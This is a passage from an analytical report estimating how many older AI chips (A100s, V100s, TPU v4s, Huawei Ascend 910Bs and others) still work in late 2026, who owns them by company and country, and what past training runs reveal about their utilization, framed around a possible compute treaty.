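An old chip that still works may be in its original data center, with a second owner or in storage. Almost all the evidence so far is about chips in service, and chips are hard to trace once they leave a rack. Epoch AI finds it harder to track clusters that go offline than new ones that start up, and Zeoli gives retirement dates without chip counts or destinations.

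*The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the hardware trader Standard Mobile Company, describes a large supply of used chips. It prices used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 each and values all data-center GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. If all of them were A100s, there would be 0.9 to 1.5 million, but the total also includes H100s and AMD chips, so the number of A100s must be smaller. The company gives no method and has an interest in making the market look large.

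Its prices also look low compared with the rents. An A100 rented out 80 percent of the time would earn between $4,300 and $8,300 a year after running costs, enough to pay for a used card in about a year or less. This may be partly because a card earns nothing without a server, a network and customers. The asking prices may also date from before the 2026 rise in rents.

No estimate exists, not even a doubtful one, of how many chips have been stored or scrapped. Recyclers may have crushed many of the V100s that left the big clouds, or those chips may be in warehouses. The survival curves are also least reliable for stored chips, because they go by calendar age and a stored chip has not gone through the same years of heat and use.

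### An estimate of working chips

A mean lifetime of 5 years looks too short for the A100. The replacement data would support 9 years or more, but they come from fairly young chips, so they cannot rule out later wear. A mean of 7 years is a reasonable middle value, though it is a judgment. The table combines these lifetimes with the low, central and high sales estimates.

| December 2026 | Low | Central | High |
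|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime | 5 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| A100s and A800s working | 0.9 million | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |
| V100s working | 0.06 million | 0.3 million | 0.9 million |
| Both, in H100e at 16 bits | 0.3 million | 0.6 million | 1.1 million |

These figures include every chip that would run if switched on, wherever it is. They are probably somewhat too high, especially for the V100, because they don't exclude chips that owners destroyed while they still worked. At the central estimate, V100s supply about 7 percent of the computing power.

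## Cluster lists and ownership estimates: who holds them

A government can hold back only the chips within its reach, so for a treaty, who owns old chips and in which countries matters more than the world total of about 1.8 million working A100s. Some researchers list clusters by name, which gives precise numbers for a small part of what NVIDIA sold. Others divide NVIDIA's revenue among its customers, which covers nearly everything sold since 2022 but identifies only the largest buyers.

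### Clusters with a name

Air Street Press, which runs the State of AI Report's index of chips and clusters, tracked 41,208 A100s in July 2026. That is 2.2 percent of the 1.9 million that NVIDIA probably sold. By October 1 the total had grown to 43,784, going by the entries in State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026):

| Cluster | Owner or operator | A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Research SuperCluster | Meta, US | 16,000 |
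| Leonardo | CINECA, Italy | 13,824 |
| Perlmutter | NERSC, US | 7,168 |
| Polaris | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 2,240 |
| DGX SuperPOD | SoftBank, Japan | about 2,000 |
| Berzelius | Linköping University, Sweden | 752 |
| Alps | CSCS, Switzerland | 576 |
| Delta | University of Illinois, US | 440 |
| Jean Zay | IDRIS, France | 416 |
| ASPIRE 2A | NSCC, Singapore | 352 |
| Gadi | NCI, Australia | 16 |

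The increase of 2,576 equals the SoftBank and Alps entries combined, so the editors probably added two old fleets rather than newly built ones. SoftBank's had been running since September 2023. Some of the listed chips may soon leave service, since State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) notes that owners are retiring several A100 fleets.

Nine of the eleven entries are public supercomputers, and they hold 59 percent of the listed chips. Worldwide, companies own far more than governments do. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 systems and found that companies' share of total computing power rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. They suspect the true share is higher, because companies publish less.

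Pilz and colleagues' dataset includes 234,000 A100s in operation in March 2025, more than five times the State of AI Report's number. Part of the gap probably comes from how the two sources treat vague announcements, such as Amazon's advertisement of clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s. Pilz and colleagues turn such statements into estimates, while the State of AI Report includes only numbers that owners have disclosed.

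Even 234,000 is only about 12 percent of the central sales estimate. Pilz and colleagues give a range of 8 to 16 percent, based on production of 1.5 to 3 million A100s. Their range happens to match the one from the sales records, but their reasoning is weak because it relies on a report that NVIDIA shipped 500,000 A100s in the third quarter of 2023. Epoch AI estimates 55,000 for that quarter.

### Why public machines are exact and private fleets are not

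A public computing center has to tell researchers what its machine contains so they can plan their work. Many centers also submit results to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. Its entries usually give the number of accelerator cores, so Pilz and colleagues could calculate the number of chips by dividing by the cores per chip. Published counts still differ slightly. The State of AI Report lists 440 A100s in Delta, while the failure study of the same machine covered 448, a difference of one eight-chip server.

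Companies have less reason to publish details of their clusters. The Top500 test takes machines and engineers away from paying work. A company may want publicity for its largest cluster, but it gains little from describing the others, and silence keeps competitors from knowing what it has. When Pilz and colleagues compared their data with public claims about each company's H100s at the end of 2024, they could account for 43 percent of Meta's, 5 percent of Google's and none of Amazon's.

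NVIDIA does not have complete information on who owns its chips either, because it sells many of them through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA tells investors that it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

The biggest V100 owners were easier to identify, because governments ran the largest AI machines of that period. Summit, at Oak Ridge, had 27,648 V100s in January 2019. Sierra, a similar machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had about 17,000. Together they probably held more than 6 percent of the V100s NVIDIA sold. Both have since shut down.

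### Dividing the sales among owners

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Another Epoch AI summary puts their share at about two-thirds. Both figures mainly reflect new chips, and Google's are mostly TPUs, which it designs itself, so shares of NVIDIA's revenue are a better guide to who owns A100s.

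Analysts' figures for 2024 imply that Microsoft provided 21 percent of NVIDIA's data-center revenue, Meta 11 percent, Amazon and Google 8 percent each, and Oracle around 5 percent. Epoch AI extends these shares to earlier years with wider margins of error. Its estimates are weak for 2022, when A100 sales peaked, and its ownership data do not cover the years before 2022.

If the hyperscalers bought about half of the A100s, as they did of later chips, the 1.9 million divide roughly as follows:

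| Owner | A100s and A800s bought | In named clusters, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | 0.9 million | 16,000 |
| Chinese buyers | 0.3 million | none |
| Everyone else | 0.7 million | 28,000 |

At a hyperscaler share of 40 percent, the last row would rise to 0.9 million; at 60 percent, it would fall to 0.5 million.

Meta's 11 percent would mean about 200,000 A100s, twelve times the number in its named cluster. That number is consistent with Meta's plans. In January 2024 it said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year and end the year with computing power equal to 600,000 of them. The remaining computing power, equal to 260,000 Hopper chips, had to come from other chips or earlier purchases, and 200,000 A100s would supply only about 63,000 chips' worth.

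Most other AI developers own few old chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's. xAI owns most of what it uses, but it began building after the H100 had replaced the A100. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. It didn't disclose the chip types or how it converted them, so the figure could include many thousands of A100s or none.

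Smaller clouds also bought fewer A100s than their prominence in the rental market might suggest. CoreWeave, the largest of them, had 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2022, or 588 watts per chip. An A100 would need about 840 watts with the same overhead as CoreWeave's later H100 servers, so many of the 17,000 must have been weaker cards. Epoch AI assumes that every GPU CoreWeave added in 2023 was an H100. On that assumption, CoreWeave bought less than 1 percent of all A100s, although it features heavily in the argument over how long they last.

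### What "other" hides

Epoch AI puts every owner it cannot identify into a category called "other", which accounts for about a quarter of all NVIDIA computing power. The category's share of A100s is probably larger, at more than a third. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but expects the category to include dozens of small clouds, national laboratories, and businesses that buy their own hardware for control or privacy. It also includes "sovereign AI" projects, NVIDIA's term for computing that governments outside the US support. These projects made up about 15 percent of NVIDIA's AI sales in 2025, too late to include many A100s.

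Named clusters account for only about 4 percent of the 0.7 million A100s in this group. No public source gives the share that ordinary businesses own. A company that bought two eight-chip servers in 2021 to keep its data in-house had no reason to announce it, and ten thousand such companies would hold 160,000 chips. The group's holdings will grow if its members buy chips that hyperscalers retire.

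### China's purchases

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China legally bought 197,789 A100s between the chip's launch in 2020 and the US export controls of October 2022. It adds 121,077 A800s, which have slower links between chips, over the following year, though both figures are less precise than they look.

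ChinaTalk considers its A100 figure one of its least certain, because NVIDIA sold the same chip in every market. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of A100s sold before the controls. The central estimate of total sales by then is about 1.5 million, which implies 150,000 to 300,000 for China. ChinaTalk's figure corresponds to a 13 percent share. Allowing for the lowest and highest total sales consistent with the sales records widens China's range to roughly 120,000 to 470,000.

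The A800 estimate has a different weakness. NVIDIA never published its revenue from the chip. Epoch AI starts from China's share of data-center revenue, about 19 percent in that period, and divides the money between the A800 and the faster H800. The interval given earlier, 93,000 to 158,000 chips, mainly reflects doubt about the price, and the division of the money adds more uncertainty. At $12,000 for an A800 and $30,000 for an H800, Chinese buyers spent about $1.5 billion on A800s and $3.5 billion on H800s. If a tenth of the H800 money had gone to A800s instead, China would have bought 29,000 more of them.

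The two central figures total 319,000 chips, or 17 percent of all A100s and A800s. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips. China bought these older chips while it could do so freely, and export controls then limited what it could add. A count of older chips therefore affects China more than its share of the world's AI computing power suggests.

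Smuggling added some A100s after the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 169,000 NVIDIA chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 66,000 to 440,000, and that about 83 percent were Hoppers. If the rest were all A100s, they numbered about 29,000. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated fewer smuggled chips but a larger share of A100s, which gives about 45,000 A100s. The individual cases that Epoch AI collected from indictments and news reports include fewer than 500 chips identifiable as A100s. By 2025 smugglers were concentrating on newer chips.

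China also has a large stock of a newer chip that a treaty might treat as a legacy accelerator. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a version of the Hopper design that NVIDIA slowed down to comply with the 2023 rules. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, less than half as much as an A100, although its memory is much faster than the A100's. Together, the H20s have more than twice the arithmetic capacity of China's A100s and A800s. An agreement that defined old chips by launch date would exclude the H20s, while one that used arithmetic speed would rank them below the A100.

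### Owners and resellers inside China

Few Chinese owners have described their fleets. High-Flyer, the investment firm that founded the AI developer DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls, or about 5 percent of the A100s China probably bought legally. The State of AI Report lists no Chinese A100 clusters. Pilz and colleagues found only about 2,000 of the more than 200,000 A800s and H800s sold.

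Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10 to 20 percent of China's total computing power, about the same share as for the United States. Chinese announcements often give the combined performance of a whole computing zone, or the number of server racks, without naming the chips, so an outsider can learn roughly how much computing power a region has but not how many A100s it contains. Secrecy has also grown. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, after US sanctions on several of its supercomputing centers. Pilz and colleagues kept their search methods for China private because someone had removed Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports or replaced them with malware.

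Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and the open resale market there makes ownership still harder to track. Epoch AI cites a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors, and a *New York Times* report from the same year that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell such chips. Many handled only dozens of chips a month, but one seller described a single order of 2,000. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, citing the trade publication Digitimes, describes a surge in companies stripping used A100s and H100s from old equipment and rebuilding them into inference systems. This trade doesn't change the national total, but the original sales record no longer identifies the current owner.

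Government purchasing records show some buyers, though only in small numbers. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips averaged about $30,000 each, so they were probably newer than the A100.

China's V100s are the least certain part of its stock. The 2022 controls did not cover the chip, so Chinese companies could keep buying it, and neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI counts it. In data from Pilz and colleagues, China's share of world computing power rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022. They are unsure whether the rise was real, and some of it came from machines with Chinese-made processors, such as Sunway OceanLight. If China had 20 percent of all V100s, it would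 have 140,000, of which perhaps 60,000 would still work. Even twice as many working chips would match only about 15,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What each state could draw on

A government could requisition chips on its own territory, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's ownership data do not show how many chips each government could requisition, because they attribute chips to companies and do not track locations. US hyperscalers build many data centers abroad, so an A100 in Ireland may belong to Microsoft, but the Irish authorities could requisition it.

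Pilz and colleagues record the location of the clusters in their dataset, and in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. If the A100s outside China were distributed the same way, 88 percent would be in the United States and 5 percent in the EU. In the State of AI Report's list, the US share is 59 percent and the EU share is 34 percent.

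Pilz and colleagues probably overstate the US share, because companies announce their largest clusters, which are mostly in the United States, and say little about smaller sites elsewhere. The State of AI Report probably overstates the EU share, because its list consists mostly of public machines, and the EU has several. Since companies own most of the chips, the true shares are probably closer to those of Pilz and colleagues. The table below assumes 75 percent for the United States and 10 percent for the EU, and adds about 35,000 smuggled A100s to China's legal purchases. It applies the same split to the V100s outside China.

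| December 2026 | Working A100s and A800s | Range | Working V100s | Both, in H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.1 million | 0.9–1.3 million | 180,000 | 370,000 |
| China | 0.33 million | 0.24–0.5 million | 60,000 | 110,000 |
| European Union | 0.15 million | 0.08–0.5 million | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| A mid-sized state | 10,000 | varies widely | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The ranges reflect only uncertainty about who holds the chips, and they keep the world total at its central value. As an illustration, the last row divides the remaining 0.2 million A100s equally among twenty countries, but actual holdings vary widely. Singapore's national center has 352 A100s, while Italy has 13,824 in its Leonardo supercomputer alone.

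No state comes close to controlling all of the world's old chips, which total 0.6 million H100e. The United States has the most, but they matter least there because it has so many newer chips. US hyperscalers own around 14 million H100e, some of it abroad, and the old chips in the country amount to less than 3 percent of that.

In China the proportion is about twice as high, with A100s, A800s and V100s supplying about 6 percent of the estimated 1.8 million H100e inside the country. ChinaTalk's central estimate of the computing power available to China is 2.8 million H100e, but Chinese companies use about 1 million of that remotely, from chips in other countries. A treaty would make the host governments responsible for declaring those chips, and China could not count on keeping access to them.

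Ownership affects how many people a government would need to involve to locate or hide its chips. Five companies probably own more than half of the US stock, so a few executives could locate hundreds of thousands of chips. Leaving those chips off a declaration would also require many employees to stay silent at firms that publish audited accounts. China has few known owners and an active resale market, so even its own government may not have a complete list and could unintentionally fail to declare tens of thousands of A100s.

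In the EU and smaller states, new purchases are quickly overtaking the old stock. The State of AI Report lists 23,536 Hopper chips in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer and up to 10,000 B200s in a Deutsche Telekom data center in Munich. Together, those two sites have nearly as much computing power as all the old chips in the EU. Armenia, which has no A100 cluster on the list, opened a site with 6,144 B200s in August 2026. That site has roughly 14,000 H100e of computing power, more than three times as much as Leonardo, the largest public A100 machine on the list.

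## Production and training records for older non-Nvidia chips

The central estimate of 0.6 million H100e in working V100s and A100s leaves out chips from every company except Nvidia. Google, Amazon and Huawei designed their own accelerators in the same years, AMD and Intel sold rivals to the A100, and the British startup Graphcore sold an unusual design in small numbers. The table gives each chip's main figures and a large training run that its users have disclosed.

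| Chip | Launch | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of an H100 | Memory (GB) | Large public training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 0.12 | 32 | Gopher, 5e23 FLOP |
| Google TPU v4 | 2020 | 275 | 0.28 | 32 | PaLM, 2.5e24; Gemini Ultra, undisclosed |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 383 | 0.39 | 128 | Poro 34B, about 2e23 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 256 | 0.26 | 32 | PanGu-Σ, 1.1 trillion parameters |
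| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 2023 | 320 | 0.32 | 64 | Pangu Ultra, about 1.1e25 |
| Amazon Trainium1 | 2022 | 190 | 0.19 | 32 | HLAT 70B, about 8e23 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 2022 | 432 | 0.44 | 96 | benchmark runs only |
| Graphcore MK2 | 2021 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.9, on the chip | benchmark runs only |

Number format matters even more here than for NVIDIA's chips. The TPU v4 and the MI250X are no faster at 8-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit, so Epoch AI's 8-bit measure gives them half the value they have in the table. A TPU v4 counts as 0.28 of an H100 at 16 bits but only 0.14 at 8 bits. The totals below use 16-bit speeds unless stated otherwise.

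### Google's TPU v3 and v4

Google connects its TPUs (tensor processing units) into large machines called pods. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that pods grew from 1,024 chips for the v3 to 4,096 for the v4.

The largest well-documented run on the v3 is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters from Google's DeepMind. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists 4,096 chips for it, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives its training compute as 5.5e23 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would need about a month. The model's parameters and the optimizer's working data took up 2.5 TiB, far more than the 16 GiB on each of a v3's two cores, so DeepMind split the model across chips within each pod and passed work from pod to pod in stages (Rae, Borgeaud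 and colleagues, *Scaling Language Models*, 2021). Splitting the work this way added only about 10 percent overhead because the links between the chips were fast.

No public count of TPU v3s exists. Epoch AI removed the chip from its 2022 production estimates in a January 2026 revision. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2022 Google had too few v3s to train large language models in a reasonable time. Even 100,000 v3s would match only about 12,000 H100s.

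Google's TPU v4 has a much stronger record. Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 of the chips for 50 days. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues report that the chips sustained 57.8 percent of peak speed, but PaLM's published total of 2.5e24 FLOP is only 34 percent of what they could have done at peak speed in that time. The lower figure is the better guide to what a stock of chips could deliver, because the higher one includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory and probably leaves out time lost to interruptions.

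Google later used a larger v4 fleet to train Gemini Ultra, its top model of 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes a single training run across pods in several data centers, in which each pod processed different data and the pods regularly combined their results. By Google's account, this generation of models lost only about 3 percent of potential training progress to failures. Google has not published the number of chips or the training compute. One v4 pod running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization would deliver about 3.9e24 FLOP, so a 1e25 FLOP run of that length would need between two and three pods.

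Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 262,500 TPU v4s between late 2022 and September 2023, with a range of roughly 175,000 to 365,000. Google buys the chips through the design company Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates their number by dividing Google's estimated spending by a modeled price. It also judges when production switched from one TPU to the next, largely from conversations with industry experts. An error in that timing would count some TPU v4s as the newer v5e, or the reverse.

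The count is also incomplete, because Google had been installing the v4 since 2020. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Google had deployed "dozens" of v4 supercomputers. Two dozen full-size supercomputers would hold 98,000 chips, and five dozen would hold 246,000, though Epoch AI's count may already include some of these. A reasonable central estimate is 0.4 million v4 chips in total, with a range of 0.26 to 0.6 million. At the central estimate, they would have the computing power of about 110,000 H100s.

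A major weakness of older TPUs as a reserve is that Google owns nearly all of them and keeps them in its own buildings. Epoch AI presumes that Google still owns every TPU in its estimates, since direct sales to other companies were due to begin only in 2026. Eight of the TPU v4 machines, with about 33,000 chips, served cloud customers, and in 2023 all eight were in Oklahoma. TPUs have no resale market like the one for A100s, and a v4 is of little use without its liquid-cooled board, Google's chip-to-chip links and Google's software. An inspector could therefore begin with Google's inventory. Only the US government could requisition many of these chips, unless Google has moved large numbers abroad.

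Google may retire its TPU v4s soon. Its carbon accounting spreads the emissions from making a TPU over six years, so the first v4s would reach the end of their assumed lives in 2026 and the last in 2029. This accounting period does not show when the chips will fail.

### AMD's MI250X

AMD launched the MI250X in November 2021. Its rated 16-bit speed is about a fifth higher than an A100's, and it has 60 percent more memory than the larger version of the A100. The two best-known machines that use it are Frontier at Oak Ridge, with about 38,000 of the chips, and LUMI in Finland, with about 12,000. Both are public supercomputers listed in the Top500 ranking, so their chips are among the easiest to locate.

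Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold another 45,000 chips in 2024. Its AMD data begin that year, after AMD had supplied both supercomputers, so adding the two figures doesn't count any chips twice. The total is about 95,000 chips, or 37,000 H100e, but it omits sales to smaller buyers in 2022 and 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that about 3,000 chips went to China, equivalent in computing power to little more than 1,000 H100s.

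Researchers have trained far smaller models on the MI250X than Google trained on its TPUs. One of the largest complete runs produced Poro 34B, a Finnish and English model trained on LUMI with 1 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and about 2e23 FLOP. A team at Oak Ridge ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's chips at about 32 percent of peak speed, but only as a speed test. The chips could evidently support larger runs, but the users of Frontier and LUMI are mostly scientists, who share the machines with many other projects. A government that took over either machine for months would interrupt work that hundreds of outside researchers depend on.

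### Amazon's Trainium1, Intel's Gaudi and Graphcore

The estimate for Amazon's older chips is the most speculative. Epoch AI's database lists 1 million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips (the latter built for running trained models) for 2024, in rows labeled "more speculative." That is the top of the range in Epoch AI's notes, which runs from 200,000 to 1 million. The low end comes from a SemiAnalysis production chart, and the high end is the research firm Omdia's total for all Amazon AI chips in 2024, minus a guess at how many were the newer Trainium2.

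Epoch AI's Amazon estimates also warrant caution, because in March 2026 it cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed the number. If there are 0.4 million older chips, near the geometric middle of the range, they are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Including Amazon's pre-2024 chips, which Epoch AI does not cover, would raise the total, but an unknown share of the 0.4 million are Inferentia chips, which are less suited to training.

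Amazon researchers trained the HLAT models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on 4,096 Trainium1 chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that Amazon also used Trainium alongside NVIDIA hardware for its larger Nova Pro model. The share of that work done on Trainium is not public. Like TPUs, Trainium chips stay in their designer's data centers, where customers can only rent them.

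Intel's Gaudi 2 has a higher peak speed than the A100, but few customers bought it. Epoch AI reports that Intel missed a sales target of $500 million for the Gaudi line in 2024. At Intel's quoted price that year of roughly $8,000 per Gaudi 2, meeting the target would have meant selling only about 60,000 chips, equivalent to 26,000 H100s. The first Gaudi, from 2019, was slower and also sold poorly. ChinaTalk found no confirmed Chinese buyers of either chip. Intel's best-known large runs are benchmarks, including one in 2023 in which 384 Gaudi 2s completed a standard portion of the training for a model the size of GPT-3.

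Graphcore's chip is much slower in training than its datasheet suggests. Its peak speed is 250 TFLOP/s, only 9 percent below the TPU v4's, but Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues found the TPU v4 more than four times as fast on two standard training benchmarks in systems of equal size. Each Graphcore chip has 900 MiB of very fast on-chip memory and no attached high-bandwidth memory. The largest system in those benchmark results had 256 chips with 225 GiB of on-chip memory in total, less than a tenth of what Gopher's training needed. No sales estimate is public, and the chip can be left out of any count of training capacity.

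The same benchmarks suggest that peak speeds understate the TPU v4's performance relative to the A100. The A100's peak speed is 13 percent higher, but the TPU v4 was between 15 and 67 percent faster in the benchmarks. The comparison comes from Google's own engineers and uses two older, small models, so it is too weak a basis for raising the TPU total by that much.

### Huawei's Ascend 910 and 910B

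Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019. Two years later it trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of the chips. PanGu-Σ, trained in 2023, had 1.1 trillion parameters but needed only 512 chips because it used a small part of its parameters for each word. Ríos and colleagues note that Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on both Ascend and NVIDIA hardware. Nobody has published a reliable count of the original 910. Epoch AI thinks the vast majority of Ascends were less than two years old when it made its estimates, so the 910 probably adds little.

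ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimate that Huawei shipped about 600,000 910Bs, with 400,000 in 2024 and 200,000 in 2025. For 2024, the *Financial Times* reported 200,000, while SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein both gave 450,000. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 and Bernstein 350,000. Adding the lowest figures for each year gives about 350,000 chips, and adding the highest gives 800,000. These totals exclude any 910Bs shipped before 2024.

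The 910B's speed is also uncertain. The usual figure is 320 TFLOP/s, but Epoch AI found specifications ranging from 280 to 400 for different versions. At the usual figure, a 910B is slightly faster than an A100, and 600,000 of them equal about 194,000 H100s. The range gives 170,000 to 243,000. ChinaTalk's total is 202,000.

These are all nominal figures, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver what their makers promise. The best evidence that they can train large models is Huawei's own training in 2025. Huawei reported training the 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips, probably 910Bs. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 1.1e25 FLOP, more than four times PaLM's total. A cluster of that size would need about four months to do this at 40 percent utilization. Later that year, Huawei reported 30 percent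 utilization when training the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 chips.

Huawei employs the engineers who designed the chips and has strong reasons to publicize success, so other developers may get worse results than Huawei reports. Few have published results from training on these chips. Ríos and colleagues examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found that Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose own documentation named Ascend hardware for training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model entirely on NVIDIA chips and reportedly used a mixture of chips for V4. But more than 40 percent of the models in the audit had no indication of their training hardware, so the scarcity of published runs is only weak evidence that few developers use the chips.

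Software is the other limit, because most training code relies on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and developers have to adapt that code to Huawei's equivalent. Results can also differ slightly between chips because they add numbers in different orders. A state could not simply add 910Bs to an A100 cluster, although ERNIE 3.0 Titan shows that skilled engineers can combine Huawei and NVIDIA chips.

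### Whether the 910B counts as an old chip

By launch date, the 910B is newer than the H100. By speed, it belongs with the A100. The US measure of total processing performance puts them almost level, at 5,120 for the 910B and 4,992 for the A100. For China, the choice changes the answer more than any uncertainty about how many A100s it bought:

| What counts as an old chip | H100e in China | Share of computing power in the country |
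|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 and V100 | 110,000 | 6% |
| The same plus the Ascend 910B | 310,000 | 17% |
| All of these plus the H20 and slower Chinese chips | 740,000 | 41% |

The last row adds China's 1.5 million H20s and about 1.2 million accelerators from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and six smaller Chinese makers. By ChinaTalk's conversions, the nine Chinese makers' chips are all slower than an A100 in 8-bit computation, but together they are equivalent to about 204,000 H100s. A treaty that exempted chips at or below the A100's speed would leave out about 30 percent of the computing power inside China, though it would still count the slightly faster 910B. Raising the limit just enough to exempt the 910B would increase the share left out to about 40 percent.

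A speed limit would have a similar effect on Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google bought 2.4 million TPU v5es, a low-cost chip introduced in 2023. Each has less than two-thirds of an A100's speed, but together they equal about 470,000 H100e, more than four times the total for the TPU v4s. The US export threshold of 4,800 would divide the chip families differently, including the 910B and the MI250X but missing the TPU v4, at 4,400, and Trainium1, at about 3,000.

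A treaty would do best to count the 910B separately from older chips. Huawei delivered most 910Bs in 2024 and 2025. If chips last 7 years on average, about three-quarters of the 910Bs delivered in 2024 would still work in 2030, compared with only about a fifth of the A100s sold in 2022. Production of the 910B is also easier to reconstruct, because Huawei alone sold the chips, nearly all of them to customers in China, and its delivery records should still exist.

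### Which families add most

The next table ranks the chip families by computing power and compares each with NVIDIA's 0.6 million H100e. The figures include failed chips, because more than 90% of the chips in the first four rows would still work if chips lasted 7 years on average.

| Family | Chips | H100e at 16 bits | Addition to NVIDIA's old stock | Main holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B (newer) | 0.6 million (0.35–0.8) | 200,000 | 33% | Chinese companies |
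| TPU v4 | 0.4 million (0.26–0.6) | 110,000 | 18% | Google |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia (speculative) | 0.4 million (0.2–1.0) | 80,000 | 13% | Amazon |
| MI250X | 95,000 | 37,000 | 6% | Frontier, LUMI, others unknown |
| Gaudi 2 | under 60,000 | under 26,000 | under 5% | mostly unknown |
| TPU v3 | no count | 12,000 per 100,000 chips | probably about 2% | Google |
| Ascend 910 | no count | 26,000 per 100,000 chips | probably under 5% | Chinese companies |
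| Graphcore MK2 | no count | negligible | negligible | unknown |

Without the 910B, the other families raise the world's old stock from 0.6 million to about 0.85 million H100e. Most of the increase is in the United States if nearly all of Google's and Amazon's chips are there. Together with Frontier, they would raise the US total from 370,000 to roughly 570,000, still only about 4 percent of what the US hyperscalers own. LUMI would add about 9 percent to the European Union's old stock. China would gain almost nothing from non-Nvidia chips of the A100's age, because Google and Amazon kept theirs and AMD sold few to China. Nearly all of China's additional capacity would come from the 910B and other recent Chinese designs.

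## Training runs of 2020 to 2023 on V100 and A100 clusters

Developers trained many of the largest language models of 2020 to 2023 on V100s and A100s. Records of those runs give actual utilization figures, which can replace the 40 percent assumed so far, and show how often large clusters of these chips broke down. In the table, the FLOP column counts six operations per parameter per token and leaves out arithmetic that the chips repeated.

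| Model | Trained | Chips | Chip-hours (million) | FLOP | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100s, perhaps 10,000 | 3.5 | 3.1e23 | 20% |
| Megatron-Turing 530B | 2021 | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s | 2.6–2.8, without downtime | 8.6e23 | 27–30% |
| OPT-175B | 2021–22 | 992 A100s | 1.3 | 3.2e23 | 21% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 384 A100s | 1.1 | 3.7e23 | 30% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2022–23 | 2,048 A100s | 1.0 | 5.5e23 | 48% |
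| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | A100s, number not disclosed | 1.7 | 8.4e23 | 43% |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | up to 4,096 A100s | about 7 | 3.8e24 | 48% |
| GPT-4 (leaked estimate) | 2022 | about 25,000 A100s | 54–60 | 2.1e25 | 32–36% |

Meta published the chip-hours for its two Llama models, and Falcon's total comes from its release announcement. OPT-175B and Falcon 180B are almost the same size and both were trained on A100s, yet Falcon's chips did more than twice as much useful work per hour. Software, networks and day-to-day operation must account for most of that difference.

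The GPT-4 row is much less certain than the others. OpenAI has disclosed nothing about how it trained the model, as *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, points out. The figures come from a leak that SemiAnalysis published in 2023. They are consistent with one another, since 25,000 A100s running for 95 days at 34 percent of peak speed would deliver about 2.2e25 FLOP. The scale is also plausible, because Huawei trained Pangu Ultra with about 1.1e25 FLOP on 8,192 chips that are only slightly faster than an A100. Without the leak, the largest A100 run in the table would be Falcon's, which used less than a fifth as much compute as the GPT-4 figure.

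### From chip-hours to FLOP

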